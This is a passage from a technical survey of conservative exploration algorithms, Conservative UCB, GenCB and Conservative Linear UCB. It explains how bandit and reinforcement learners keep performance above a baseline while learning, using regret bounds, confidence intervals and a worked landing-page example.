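# Learning policies without falling below a safety baseline, from multi-armed bandits to Markov decision processes

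## Background: bandits, Markov decision processes and safety relative to a baseline

Conservative exploration is the part of machine learning concerned with finding a better policy, or way of acting, while keeping performance close to that of a trusted policy already in use, called the baseline policy. To improve on the baseline, a learner has to try options whose value it does not know, and some of them will turn out worse. Conservative exploration methods limit how much the learner can lose while it learns, and they come with a proof that the limit holds.

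Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, illustrate the problem with a fictional company, Zonlex, which earns a small sum for every click on its landing page. Its engineers have worked on the page for years, but the manager suspects that other content would earn a good deal more. Zonlex needs cash to operate and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any time. The manager is afraid to deploy a standard learning algorithm because it would experiment most at the start, when it has the least data. Internet companies usually run an A/B test, which shows the alternative to a small share of visitors for a while. If the two pages differ only slightly, though, finding the better one can take too long, and stopping early wastes part of the gain. Wu and colleagues want an algorithm that keeps learning while its total earnings never drop below 90% of what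 the current page would have earned.

### The four settings

The simplest model of this situation is the multi-armed bandit. The name comes from a gambler facing a row of slot machines that look alike but pay differently. A learner has K options, called arms, and picks one in each of T rounds. It then receives a reward drawn from that arm's own probability distribution, which is fixed but unknown to the learner. For Zonlex, each candidate page is an arm, each visitor is a round, and each click is a reward of 1. The learner sees only the reward of the arm it chose, so Zonlex never finds out whether the same visitor would have clicked on a different page. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) calls this bandit feedback.

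Because of that missing information, a learner cannot just choose whichever arm looks best so far. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) gives an example with two arms. One always yields 0.5, and the other yields 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. A learner that tries each arm once and then stays with the higher average has a 1/4 chance of drawing a zero from the better arm and never trying it again. In that case, it receives 0.25 less per round, on average, than the better arm would yield. Exploration, the deliberate choice of an arm that does not currently look best, is the only protection against this, but it also causes the losses that worry Zonlex's manager.

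In a contextual bandit, the learner receives information before each choice, such as a visitor's location or a patient's test results. The best arm may depend on this context, so the learner looks for a policy, a rule that maps each context to an action. It will seldom see exactly the same context twice, so it has to generalise. The most common assumption is a linear model, in which each pair of context and action has a known feature vector of d numbers and the expected reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. The weights are unknown but the same for all pairs, so the learner can use one visitor's click to improve its estimates for other visitors.

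In a bandit with continuous actions, the learner chooses a number or a vector, such as a price, a drug dose or the gain of a motor controller. It cannot try infinitely many actions, so it must infer the values of untried actions from those it has tried. How far it can extrapolate depends on the assumed shape of the reward function. Slivkins contrasts linear functions, where an observation at one point is informative about points very far away, with Lipschitz functions, whose slope has a known limit and where an observation is informative only about nearby points. The Lipschitz assumption is weaker, and under it a learner can establish the safety only of actions close to those it has already tried.

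In a Markov decision process (MDP), unlike in a bandit, the environment has a state, and each action both earns a reward and sets the probabilities of the next state. In the finite-horizon version, the learner acts in episodes of H steps, each from a starting state. A policy now maps states to actions, and its value is its expected total reward over an episode. A tabular MDP has finitely many states and actions, and the learner makes separate estimates for each state-action pair. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Reduction-Based Framework for Conservative Bandits and Reinforcement Learning* that the multi-armed bandit is the special case with one state and one step. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020) warn in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* that, with more states, a single action can look harmless and still lead to a state from which even the baseline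 recovers slowly.

### Regret, confidence bounds and the UCB rule

Write μ(a) for the expected reward of arm a, μ⋆ for the highest expected reward of any arm, and aₜ for the arm played in round t. The regret after t rounds is the total expected reward lost compared with always playing the best arm:

R(t) = t · μ⋆ − [μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ)]

Some papers call this pseudo-regret, because it leaves out the noise in the rewards. If regret grows more slowly than t, the average loss per round shrinks towards zero, which is the usual test of whether an algorithm learns. But regret is a total, so it doesn't show when the losses occur. An algorithm can have low regret over a million visitors and still incur most of it in the first week, when Zonlex has nothing saved up to cover it.

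To explore sensibly, a learner needs to know how far to trust its averages. A confidence bound is an upper or lower limit on an unknown quantity that holds with a stated probability given the data. For rewards between 0 and 1, Slivkins uses the average reward of an arm plus or minus

√(2 log T / n)

where n is the number of times the learner has played that arm. Over 10,000 rounds, this margin is about 0.43 after 100 plays and about 0.21 after 400. Four times the data halves the uncertainty, and early on the interval covers most of the possible range.

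The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule plays the arm with the highest upper bound. An arm's upper bound can be high because its average is high, so playing it earns well, or because the learner has hardly tried it, so playing it is informative. The rule also limits the loss in each round. As long as the bounds are valid, the best arm's upper bound is at least μ⋆, so the chosen arm's is too. The chosen arm's true mean is at most twice the margin below its upper bound, so the loss in that round is at most twice the margin, and every play of the arm makes the margin smaller.

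This way of ranking actions is known as optimism. It helps the learner learn but is risky for the manager, because at the start it favours the arms with the widest intervals. Most conservative methods keep the optimistic ranking and add a pessimistic check. Before playing the proposed action, they assess its safety at the least favourable value consistent with the data. If the action fails the check, the learner plays the baseline as a fallback in that round.

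### The conservative constraint and its budget

Let μ₀ be the expected reward of the baseline, Δ₀ = μ⋆ − μ₀ its gap to the optimum, and α the fraction of baseline performance that the learner may lose. Zonlex has α = 0.1. The conservative constraint is

μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ₀  for every t from 1 to T

The budget is the left side minus the right side:

Zₜ = μ(a₁) + μ(a₂) + … + μ(aₜ) − (1 − α) · t · μ₀

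The constraint holds exactly when the budget never goes below zero. Each round of baseline play adds αμ₀ to the budget. Suppose Zonlex's current page, the baseline, earns 0.50 per visitor and the constraint tolerates a loss of up to 10%, so the floor rises by 0.45 per visitor. Showing the current page then adds 0.05 to the budget. Showing a page that earns 0.25 removes 0.20, which takes four visitors to the current page to offset. A page that earns nothing requires nine. A page that earns 0.47 is worse than the baseline but still adds 0.02, because it earns more than the floor requires.

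Much of the difficulty comes from requiring the constraint to hold for every t. Wu and colleagues note that earlier algorithms met such a constraint at one fixed future time but explored too much at the beginning to meet it throughout. *Improved Algorithms for Conservative Exploration in Bandits* (2020) also considers an intermediate case in which the constraint applies only at set checkpoints, as when a manager looks at the figures every few days.

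The formula also applies to the richer settings, with small changes. In a contextual bandit, the baseline's expected reward varies with the context, so the right side sums the baseline's expected rewards over the observed contexts. In an episodic MDP, t counts episodes, and the values of policies replace the expected rewards of arms.

The learner cannot compute its budget because the budget depends on unknown expected rewards. Conservative UCB, the method of Wu and colleagues, instead uses a lower confidence bound on the budget.

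### Where the methods differ

Under the conservative constraint, good rounds can make up for bad ones. That suits revenue, which a company can save, but it suits medicine badly, because one patient's better-than-expected result in March does not make up for harm to another in April. A per-round constraint (papers call it "stage-wise") applies to each action separately. *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints* (Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett, 2024) describes the difference in terms of the permitted actions. Under a summed constraint, the set of permitted actions in a round depends on everything the learner has done before, whereas under a per-round constraint it does not depend on history. The learner's knowledge of that set still improves with data, but good earlier rounds no longer allow worse later ones. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under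 Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) makes the same point for MDPs with a constraint on every episode, where playing the baseline early to build up a budget, the key idea of most earlier work, is no longer feasible.

A constraint can apply to expected rewards or to the rewards actually received. Constraining received rewards sounds safer but is harder to satisfy, because those rewards depend partly on luck. For example, half of all visitors click on the Zonlex page. If the floor is 0.45 actual clicks per visitor, the company has a 50% chance of breaking it with the first visitor, even if it changes nothing. Garcelon and colleagues reject a constraint on received rewards in MDPs for this reason. Even the optimal policy can violate it through bad luck, and an allowance for luck would have to grow with the square root of the elapsed time. Du, Wang and Huang (2020), in *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution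 to Conservative Bandit Problems*, do constrain received rewards, and require the constraint to hold with certainty. They can do so because their baseline gives a known constant reward, so falling back on it involves no luck. The two positions are compatible because Garcelon and colleagues consider a noisy baseline.

An action can also cause harm that its reward does not measure. A recommendation may attract clicks but make customers less likely to return, and a drug may relieve a symptom but cause side effects. In such cases each action produces two signals, a reward to maximise and a cost to keep below a threshold τ. The baseline then supplies an action whose cost is already below τ, instead of setting a minimum reward. Pacchiano and colleagues call such an action "absolutely necessary" in their setting, because the constraint applies from the first round. Problems with a natural zero have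 such an action automatically. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026), for example, studies doses between 0 and 1, where a dose of zero has no cost. The paper limits the cost that actually occurs, so a patient's bad reaction can exceed the limit by chance even when the learner's estimate of the average reaction is perfect.

Most analyses assume that the baseline's reward, μ₀, is known. Wu et al. and Yang et al. justify this assumption on the ground that a company has usually run its baseline for a long time. That is reasonable for an established website, but less so in a contextual problem, where the baseline's reward must be known for each kind of visitor. If the learner must estimate μ₀, the floor becomes uncertain, and the least favourable value of μ₀ is not always the highest, because a higher μ₀ raises both the floor and what the learner earned whenever it played the baseline.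 Even long experience with the baseline may teach the learner almost nothing about the alternatives. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) explains that data from the baseline's own actions may determine its reward precisely but reveal the unknown weights in only a few directions.

All of this assumes a learner that acts while it learns. The alternative is to learn from logged data, which record what the baseline did and what happened. Off-policy evaluation uses these data to estimate how well a different policy would do, and the new policy replaces the baseline only if the estimate is good enough. The test exposes nobody to exploratory actions, but the learner cannot collect observations that are missing from the log. Garcelon and colleagues note that this often requires the baseline itself to have explored widely. For example, if Zonlex never showed a page to anyone, its log contains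 no data on how people respond to that page.

### What "with high probability" rests on

Most guarantees in this field hold with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a small number that the user picks. The proofs generally define what Slivkins calls the clean event, in which every confidence interval contains the true value for every arm in every round, and show that it has probability at least 1 − δ. The rest of the argument is deterministic. If the clean event holds, the lower bound on the budget is valid, so the budget is above zero whenever the lower bound is. For a summed constraint on expected reward, δ therefore limits the probability of any violation during the whole run. With δ = 0.05, the learner may break the constraint in up to one run in twenty, and the theorem doesn't limit the size of the violation in those runs.

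Textbook confidence intervals may not be valid here, because the learner decides what data to collect. Slivkins gives the example of an algorithm that plays an arm twice, plays it a third time only if both rewards were zero, and then never plays it again. If that arm has three observations, the first two must be zeros, so an interval for three independent draws does not apply. Widening the intervals until they hold for every possible number of plays at once solves this problem. In the simplest version that Wu and colleagues use, the margin after n plays is √(2 log(Kn³/δ) / n). A smaller δ widens the intervals, which makes a conservative learner fall back on the baseline more often.

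The probability calculation also assumes limits on the noise, a reward distribution that does not change over time and, in linear problems, a reward that is linear in the features. If visitors' tastes change in December, confidence intervals built from November's clicks may no longer contain the true values, and the learner can use up its budget while its safety check still passes.

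## Multi-armed bandits: Conservative UCB

In a multi-armed bandit, the learner estimates every arm separately, so it learns nothing about one page from clicks on another. It therefore has to explore more, but its budget is simple to calculate. Wu and colleagues number the baseline arm 0 and let K count only the alternatives. They assume that all expected rewards lie between 0 and 1 and, at first, that the learner knows μ₀. They compare two ways of meeting the conservative constraint. The learner can save the whole budget before it explores, or it can save a little at a time as exploration requires.

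### BudgetFirst

The obvious approach is to play the baseline until the budget can absorb any loss that later exploration might cause. Wu and colleagues call this BudgetFirst. It relies on a worst-case guarantee for a version of UCB, whose regret over T rounds is with high probability at most

R_worst = O(√(K · T · log(log(T)/δ)))

UCB can't fall behind the baseline by more than its worst-case regret, R_worst, because the baseline earns no more than the best arm. The constraint allows a loss of αμ₀ per round, or αμ₀t after t rounds. So the learner plays the baseline for about t₀ = R_worst/(αμ₀) rounds, until the allowed loss reaches R_worst, and then runs UCB without further checks.

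Each round of waiting adds Δ₀ to the regret, so the whole wait adds Δ₀ · R_worst/(αμ₀). If the baseline is far from optimal, Δ₀ is a sizeable constant and total regret is on the order of 1/(αμ₀) times that of plain UCB. For Zonlex, with α = 0.1 and μ₀ = 0.5, that factor is 20. The increase is multiplicative because the length of the wait is proportional to UCB's worst-case regret, which grows with √T.

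The wait can be longer than the whole run. If there are four alternatives, 10,000 rounds and δ = 1/10,000, and the constant hidden in the O is 1, then R_worst is about 676 and the wait is about 13,500 rounds, so the learner never explores. Over a million rounds, with δ = 1/1,000,000, the wait is about 162,000 rounds, or 16% of the run. BudgetFirst also has to know T in advance.

### Conservative UCB, step by step

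Conservative UCB saves only enough for the next exploratory play. In each round t it does the following:

1. For each alternative i, it computes an upper and a lower confidence bound from the arm's average reward and its number of plays nᵢ so far. The lower bound λᵢ is never less than 0. For the baseline, both bounds equal μ₀.
2. It proposes the arm J with the highest upper bound, as UCB would.
3. It computes a lower bound on what the budget would be after playing J: ξ = n₀μ₀ + n₁λ₁ + … + n_Kλ_K + λ_J − (1 − α) · t · μ₀.
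4. If ξ is at least 0, it plays J. Otherwise it falls back on the baseline.

If the confidence intervals are valid, the constraint holds in every round, because an exploratory play that passes the check leaves the budget at or above zero and falling back to the baseline only adds to it.

In the Zonlex example, the learner has no data on the alternatives at the start, so their lower bounds are 0. The first pull of an alternative may earn 0.45 less than the constraint requires, and each baseline play earns only 0.05 more than required, so the learner plays the baseline nine times first. In round 10, ξ = 9 × 0.5 + 0 − 10 × 0.45 = 0, which passes the check, and the learner tries its first alternative. One observation can't raise the lower bound above 0, even if the visitor clicked, so the learner plays the baseline nine more times before exploring again.

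The width of the intervals determines how long the nine-to-one ratio lasts. With four alternatives and δ = 1/10,000, an arm that averages 0.6 needs about 142 plays before the simple margin √(2 log(Kn³/δ) / n) drops below 0.6 and the lower bound becomes positive. Wu and colleagues also give a tighter formula, in which n enters the logarithmic part only through log log n, and this reduces the number to about 48.

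In step 3, the learner values all of an arm's past plays at the arm's current lower bound, so early plays that first counted as a total loss count as a smaller loss once evidence raises that bound. Arm i ties up nᵢ(0.45 − λᵢ) of the budget. For an arm that keeps averaging 0.6, this amount peaks at about 29 after some 194 plays (using the tighter formula), which takes roughly 580 baseline plays to cover. It returns to zero after about 790 plays, and from then on the arm adds to the budget, which allows the learner to explore other arms.

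Wu and colleagues also consider another fallback, playing the arm with the highest lower bound instead of the baseline. By then, this arm may be an alternative that the data show to be better than the baseline. They recommend this version in practice, though they argue that it improves regret by at most a constant factor. A reviewer for ICML, the conference that published the paper, suggested playing the arm with the highest upper bound among those that pass the check. In their public reply, Wu and colleagues wrote that this rule satisfies the constraint but can fail as a learning algorithm, because optimistic choices may not build up enough budget to explore the remaining arms.

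### The regret bound

With probability at least 1 − δ, Conservative UCB satisfies the constraint throughout, and its regret after T rounds is at most

Σ (4L/Δᵢ + Δᵢ) + 2(K + 1)Δ₀/(αμ₀) + (6L/(αμ₀)) · Σ Δ₀/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ)

where Δᵢ is the gap between arm i and the best arm. The first sum runs over the alternatives with a positive gap and the second over all alternatives. L is the numerator of the squared margin at n = T, so it grows no faster than log T for a fixed δ. The first sum is the ordinary cost of learning with UCB, and the other two terms are the cost of conservatism. In the worst case over all possible gaps, the bound becomes

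O(√(K · T · L) + K · L/(αμ₀))

so the constraint adds a term of order K log(T)/(αμ₀) and leaves the √T term alone. Ignoring constants and logarithms, four alternatives over 10,000 rounds give 200 for learning plus 80 for the constraint, whereas BudgetFirst gives 200 × 20 = 4,000. Over a million rounds, the figures are 2,000 plus 80 for Conservative UCB and 40,000 for BudgetFirst.

The proof comes down to counting the baseline plays. If the intervals are valid, the learner plays a suboptimal alternative at most 4L/Δᵢ² + 1 times, by the same argument as for plain UCB. Now look at the last round in which the learner fell back on the baseline. The check must have failed in that round, so ξ was negative. Rearranging that inequality gives

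αμ₀ · n₀ < 1 + Σ nᵢ · [(1 − α)μ₀ − λᵢ]

The left side is the budget saved by the baseline plays, and the right side is the budget taken up by the alternatives, plus at most 1 for the current round. Each alternative takes up at most nᵢ[(1 − α)μ₀ − μᵢ] + √(L · nᵢ).

If the arm's mean is below the floor, both parts grow with nᵢ, but UCB soon stops playing the arm. If its mean is above the floor, the first part is negative and eventually outweighs the square root, as it did for the arm with mean 0.6. Either way, the share is at most 6L/max(Δᵢ, Δ₀ − Δᵢ) + 2. The sum of the shares, divided by αμ₀, bounds n₀, and each baseline play adds Δ₀ to the regret.

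Because of the factor Δ₀, the detailed bound can be much smaller than the worst-case bound. If the baseline is already close to optimal and most alternatives are clearly bad, UCB discards them quickly and the fallback rounds lose little, even under a strict α. Wu and colleagues therefore consider the detailed bound more informative. But if α is of order 1/T, the total tolerated loss is constant however long the run lasts, and they call the problem trivially hard.

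A user may also prefer a guarantee that holds on average over runs to one that holds with high probability. To provide this, Wu and colleagues set δ = 1/T and replace α with the slightly stricter (α − δ)/(1 − δ), which compensates for the rare runs in which the confidence intervals fail. The order of the regret bound stays the same.

### When the learner does not know μ₀

If the baseline's reward μ₀ is unknown, the learner builds a confidence interval for it, as for any other arm. In the check, μ₀ enters both the reward from baseline plays and the floor, so its net coefficient is n₀ − (1 − α)t. Wu and colleagues insert the upper bound on μ₀. When the learner has played the baseline in less than a 1 − α share of the rounds, the coefficient is negative and the upper bound is the least favourable value. When the share is larger, the upper bound may make ξ too high, but the floor is still met,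 because the baseline plays alone earn at least (1 − α)tμ₀ in expectation and the other plays can't earn less than zero in expectation.

Not knowing μ₀ has little effect on the regret bound, raising a constant from 6 to 7. This result is specific to the multi-armed bandit, where the baseline is a single arm whose only unknown is its mean reward μ₀, and every fallback to that arm gives another sample for estimating it.

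### Rewards chosen by an adversary

Confidence intervals are useless if rewards follow no fixed distribution. In the adversarial version of the problem, an opponent who knows the learner's strategy sets the alternatives' rewards, between 0 and 1, in every round, while the baseline's reward stays fixed at a known μ₀. The learner can protect itself only by randomising its choices.

Wu and colleagues put a wrapper around any adversarial bandit algorithm whose regret has a high-probability bound at all times. Before round t, the learner adds up the rewards it has received and assumes the next one will be zero. If the total is at least (1 − α)tμ₀, the inner algorithm chooses the arm. Otherwise the learner plays the baseline. The check uses no estimates, so the constraint holds with certainty, and the probability δ applies only to the regret bound.

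The penalty is larger, at about KL²/(αμ₀)² compared with KL/(αμ₀) for random rewards. The square comes from the proof. The inner algorithm guarantees regret of about √(Kt) after t rounds, and fallbacks end permanently once the tolerated loss αμ₀t exceeds that regret, at about t = K/(αμ₀)². The proof counts every round up to that point as a complete loss. For Zonlex with four alternatives, ignoring logarithms, the penalty is 1,600 instead of 80. Wu and colleagues could not tell whether the larger penalty was due to the algorithm, the analysis or the problem itself.

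Another line of work on adversarial rewards limits the loss to an absolute amount instead of a fraction. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) studies a learner that picks a set of arms in each round, such as the roads on a route, and sees the loss of each arm it picked. Its algorithm, DUET, mixes a learning algorithm with the baseline. DUET doubles the learning algorithm's share when that algorithm's estimated loss is far enough below the baseline's, and restarts with a smaller share when the learning algorithm's estimated regret exceeds a limit.

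The expected loss relative to the baseline grows only with log T, while regret against an adversary stays near √T. In the long run, this limit is much tighter than Zonlex's, which tolerates a loss proportional to T. But the guarantee holds on average at each fixed horizon, whereas Wu and colleagues' covers all rounds of a run at once. It also requires a randomised baseline that selects every arm with some positive probability, so that playing the baseline also explores. Zonlex's current page is a single arm and doesn't meet that condition, so DUET leaves Wu and colleagues' question open.

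### How much of the penalty is unavoidable

For random rewards, Wu and colleagues prove a lower bound. Suppose that rewards have normally distributed noise with variance 1, and that an algorithm earns at least (1 − α)μ₀T in expectation whatever the means of the alternatives are. Then for some choice of those means its expected regret is at least

max( K/((16e + 8)αμ₀), √(KT)/√(16e + 8) )

where 16e + 8 is about 51.5. The theorem requires both μ₀ and 1 − μ₀ to be at least √(K/T) times the larger of 1/(2√α) and √(e + 1/2), which rules out very short runs and extremely small α. The algorithm may know μ₀.

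The problem is hard when one alternative is slightly better than the baseline and all the others are slightly worse. Call the difference Δ. The learner has to play an arm about 1/(4Δ²) times to find out whether it is the good one. If all K alternatives are worse, testing them reduces the total reward by K/(4Δ), and the constraint allows a loss of only αμ₀T. A learner that respects the constraint therefore can't reliably detect an advantage smaller than about K/(4αμ₀T), and if it misses an advantage of that size for T rounds, it forgoes about K/(4αμ₀) in reward.

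Lattimore (2015) had already proved, in *The Pareto Regret Frontier for Bandits*, that if an algorithm guarantees regret of at most B relative to one arm, its worst-case regret relative to some other arm is at least of order TK/B. The conservative constraint sets B = αμ₀T for the baseline, which gives the same expression, K/(αμ₀). Wu and colleagues' theorem is slightly stronger because it covers algorithms that know μ₀.

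The lower bound matches the upper bound for Conservative UCB in the worst case, up to logarithmic factors, but it is less informative about moderate constraints. With four alternatives, μ₀ = 0.5 and 10,000 rounds, the constraint term exceeds the √(KT) term only when α is below about 0.0056. At Zonlex's α = 0.1, the constraint term is about 1.6 and the √(KT) term is about 28, so the theorem doesn't show that the constraint adds any regret beyond that of ordinary learning. Later work refines the bound.

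The proof uses the constraint only in the final round, so letting the learner fall below the floor earlier, as long as it recovers by the end, improves the best possible worst-case guarantee by at most a logarithmic factor. The simulations show that it can help a good deal on a typical problem.

### The 2016 simulations

Wu and colleagues tested the algorithms on one problem, in which the baseline arm has mean reward 0.5 and the other four arms have means 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. Each data point is an average over about 4,000 runs. In one experiment they fixed the horizon at 10,000 rounds and varied α from 0 to 1, and in the other they fixed α at 0.1 and extended the horizon to 100,000.

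Conservative UCB had higher regret per round than UCB when α was small, but at α = 0.1 it nearly matched UCB by the end of the long runs. The version that had to estimate μ₀ did only slightly worse than the version that knew it. BudgetFirst spent a long time building up its budget before it explored. At α = 1, where the constraint has no effect, it benefited from knowing μ₀, which let it rule out the baseline arm early.

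The comparison also included Unbalanced MOSS, an algorithm from Lattimore's paper. It takes a regret target for each arm as an input, so the user can set a low target for regret relative to the baseline and accept more relative to the other arms. At α = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds, the chosen targets are about 143 for the baseline and 280 for each alternative, up to constant factors. The constraint allows a total loss of 500 by the end of such a run, which is above both targets, but only 5 after the first 100 rounds, and Unbalanced MOSS explores most at the beginning. It did very well on regret, but Wu and colleagues report that it broke the constraint in the early rounds. Its guarantee applies only at the last round, only in expectation, and only if the user knows μ₀.

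This is weak evidence about safety, because the published plots show only regret and not how often or how badly any algorithm broke the constraint. The constraint is also easy to meet at α = 0.1. The four alternatives average 0.45, exactly the floor, so a learner that played them equally often would meet the constraint in expectation. Conservative UCB runs without this information, and most of its early fallbacks guard against losses that wouldn't have occurred on this problem.

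### Constraining the rewards actually received

The ICML reviewer who proposed the other fallback rule also objected to the story about Zonlex, arguing that a manager who needs cash cares about the money received, not expected rewards. Wu and colleagues replied that expected rewards measure the algorithm's performance without the noise, and that the manager has already lived with that noise while using the baseline. They added that a small change to the budget would cover actual payoffs, adding regret of order Δ₀L/(αμ₀)². They promised to include this result, but the final paper doesn't contain it.

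Du and colleagues worked out this case in 2020. Their algorithm, GenCB, wraps an ordinary bandit algorithm and uses the same check as Wu and colleagues' adversarial version. The learner explores when the rewards received so far would satisfy the constraint even if the next reward were zero. They contributed an analysis for random rewards, which gives a much better bound than the adversarial analysis.

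In the Zonlex example, assuming that the current page gives a constant reward of 0.5, GenCB also starts with nine baseline plays. If the tenth visitor clicks on a new page, the total reward is 5.5. The check in round 11 requires only 4.95, so the learner can explore again immediately. If the tenth visitor doesn't click, nine more baseline plays follow. A page with a 40% click rate falls short of the floor by 0.05 per visitor on average, which one baseline play makes up. Conservative UCB counts the same page as falling short by 0.45 per visitor until the page's lower bound rises above zero. GenCB therefore returns to the baseline much less often.

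Du and colleagues prove that GenCB's expected regret is at most that of the inner algorithm plus CΔ₀, where C doesn't depend on T. With UCB inside, the penalty is of order

HΔ₀/(αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)) · [log(H/(αμ₀(Δ₀ + αμ₀)))]²

where H is the sum of 1/Δᵢ over the suboptimal alternatives. The proof again starts from the last fallback. Let m be the number of exploratory plays up to then. Leaving out small constants, the failed check implies

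αμ₀ · n₀ < −(Δ₀ + αμ₀) · m + (regret of UCB after m plays) + (noise of order √(m log t))

where t is the round of that last fallback. The first term on the right falls in proportion to m, because a learner that plays mostly the best arm earns Δ₀ + αμ₀ more per round than the floor requires. The other two terms grow more slowly than m. The right side therefore has a maximum that depends on T only through t, and t is just n₀ + m + 1. Solving for n₀ gives a limit that holds for any horizon. Wu and colleagues' proof, by contrast, bounds each arm's share separately and never lets the surplus from a good arm offset the cost of a bad one.

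The improvement is asymptotic. On the 2016 test problem at α = 0.1, the explicit constants in Du and colleagues' proof give an upper bound of about five billion baseline plays, while the corresponding formula for Conservative UCB gives about 54,000 at a horizon of 10,000 rounds. Both bounds exceed the length of the run, so neither is useful for predicting what happens in it. The bounds also differ in form partly because the guarantees are of different types. The horizon enters Conservative UCB's penalty mainly because users conventionally set δ = 1/T, and GenCB has no δ.

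The experiments by Du and colleagues are more informative about practical performance. They used 24, 72 or 144 alternatives with means spaced evenly from 0.8 down to 0.2, a baseline of 0.7, and α of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.15. This is a harder test than the 2016 one, because the alternatives average 0.5, well below the floor of 0.63 at α = 0.1. Over 50 runs per setting, plain UCB lost more in the early phase than the constraint allows. GenCB met the constraint and ended with clearly lower regret than Conservative UCB. Its extra regret compared with UCB stopped growing as the runs went on.

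The two conservative algorithms satisfy different constraints, however. After a lucky click on a poor page, GenCB can send more visitors to poor pages, so in a single run the sum of expected rewards can fall below the floor even though the sum of rewards received never does.

The certainty also depends on the baseline's reward being constant, though Du and colleagues note that a random reward also works if it always stays within a known interval above zero. A page that gets either one click or none from each visitor doesn't qualify, because its reward can be zero. The same wrapper works with algorithms for linear bandits, and Du and colleagues also adapt it to problems where the goal is steady rewards as well as high ones.

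Nouli, Sentenac and Schiffer (2026), in *SHPRR*, consider a learner that must identify the best arm and then stop. The learner knows the baseline's mean, μ₀, but can't play the baseline as a fallback. Its accumulated shortfall, the sum of μ₀ minus each received reward, must never exceed a fixed allowance. A reward above μ₀ restores some of that allowance.

Nouli and colleagues' algorithm works in phases and discards the worse half of the remaining arms after each phase. The early phases lose the most reward per play because the bad arms are still present, so the algorithm can assign them more of the allowance. With eight arms and shares proportional to the number of arms remaining, the three phases receive 57%, 29% and 14%. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, this split matched or beat an equal one.

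## Contextual linear bandits: Conservative Linear UCB

Conservative UCB builds up a budget for every arm separately, so its penalty grows with the number of arms. The method becomes impractical if Zonlex can combine headlines, images and offers into thousands of pages, or if the best page depends on the visitor. A linear model avoids this because all pages share the same unknown weights. Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues use such a model in *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits*. Their algorithm, Conservative Linear UCB (CLUCB), explores only if the conservative constraint would hold under the least favourable weights consistent with the data.

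### Shared weights and the confidence ellipsoid

In the linear model, the expected reward of an action with feature vector φ is

⟨θ⋆, φ⟩ = θ⋆₁φ₁ + θ⋆₂φ₂ + … + θ⋆_d φ_d

where θ⋆ is the vector of unknown weights. A feature can describe the visitor as well as the page, for example whether a page with a video appears on a phone. Kazerouni and colleagues assume that θ⋆ has length at most B, that feature vectors have length at most D, and that expected rewards lie between 0 and 1. They also assume that the noise has tails no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Clicks meet this last condition with σ = 0.5.

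Suppose Zonlex's pages differ in only two features, a video (0 or 1) and a discount (0, 0.5 or 1), with true weights of 0.3 and 0.4. The current page has the video and half the discount, so it earns 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5 per visitor. A page with only the video earns 0.3, a page with only the full discount earns 0.4, and a page with both earns 0.7.

The learner estimates the weights by regularised least squares. Let V = λI + Σφφᵀ, where the sum runs over the exploratory plays so far and λ is a positive number that keeps the estimate stable when there are few data. The estimate is θ̂ = V⁻¹Σφy, where y is the observed reward. The learner then treats as plausible all weights θ that satisfy

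√((θ − θ̂)ᵀV(θ − θ̂)) ≤ β, with β = σ√(d · log((1 + (m + 1)D²/λ)/δ)) + B√λ

where m is the number of exploratory plays. These weights form an ellipsoid around θ̂, which is narrow in directions where the learner has many data and wide where it has few. With probability at least 1 − δ, the ellipsoid contains the true weights in every round of the run. For a single action, it gives the confidence interval

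⟨θ̂, φ⟩ ± β√(φᵀV⁻¹φ)

Suppose that Zonlex has shown the video-only page and the discount-only page 1,000 times each, with δ = 0.05, λ = 2 and B = 1. Nobody has seen the page with both features, but its estimated reward is about 0.70 with a margin of 0.17, so its lower bound of 0.53 is above the floor of 0.45. Conservative UCB would assume that this page earns nothing. If all 2,000 visitors had instead seen the video-only page, the margin for the combined page would be about 2.6, too wide to be useful for a reward between 0 and 1, because the learner can generalize only along directions that it has explored.

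The transfer also depends on the linear model. If visitors find a page with both a video and a discount confusing, the true reward may be below 0.53, and the learner can't detect this until it shows the page. CLUCB's test also needs numerical rewards, so it fails when people report only which of two options they prefer.

### CLUCB, step by step

In each round, CLUCB does the following:

1. It computes the ellipsoid from the exploratory plays so far.
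2. It proposes the action with the highest upper bound, as the ordinary linear UCB algorithm would.
3. It adds up the feature vectors of all exploratory plays, including the proposed one, to get a vector z. The lowest total reward for these plays at any plausible weights is ⟨θ̂, z⟩ − β√(zᵀV⁻¹z).
4. It adds the known rewards of the baseline in the fallback rounds. If the total is at least 1 − α times what the baseline would have earned in all rounds so far, it plays the proposed action. Otherwise it falls back on the baseline.

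Step 3 applies the same weights to every play, which makes the test less strict than a sum of separate worst cases. After the 2,000 plays in the example, the deduction for uncertainty is about 166 clicks. Adding up separate lower bounds for the two pages would deduct about 235, because it would combine the lowest plausible weight for the video with the lowest plausible weight for the discount, a combination that the ellipsoid excludes.

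However, CLUCB is stricter at the start. Before the learner has any data, it treats all weights of length up to B as possible, including negative ones, and the published test doesn't use the fact that expected rewards can't be negative. In the example, the learner first proposes the page with both features, which it values at −1.41 at worst. CLUCB therefore needs 38 baseline plays before it can explore, while Conservative UCB needs nine.

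The learner doesn't update the ellipsoid in fallback rounds. Kazerouni and colleagues chose this mainly to keep the analysis simple, reasoning that the baseline's rewards are already known. But the learner could use those known rewards to help determine the weights. In the example, the current page's reward implies that the video's weight plus half the discount's weight is 0.5, which leaves only one weight to learn.

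*Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) uses the name "conservative linear bandits" for a stricter problem, in which the reward in every round must be at least 1 − α times the baseline's reward.

### Why the cost of conservatism stays constant

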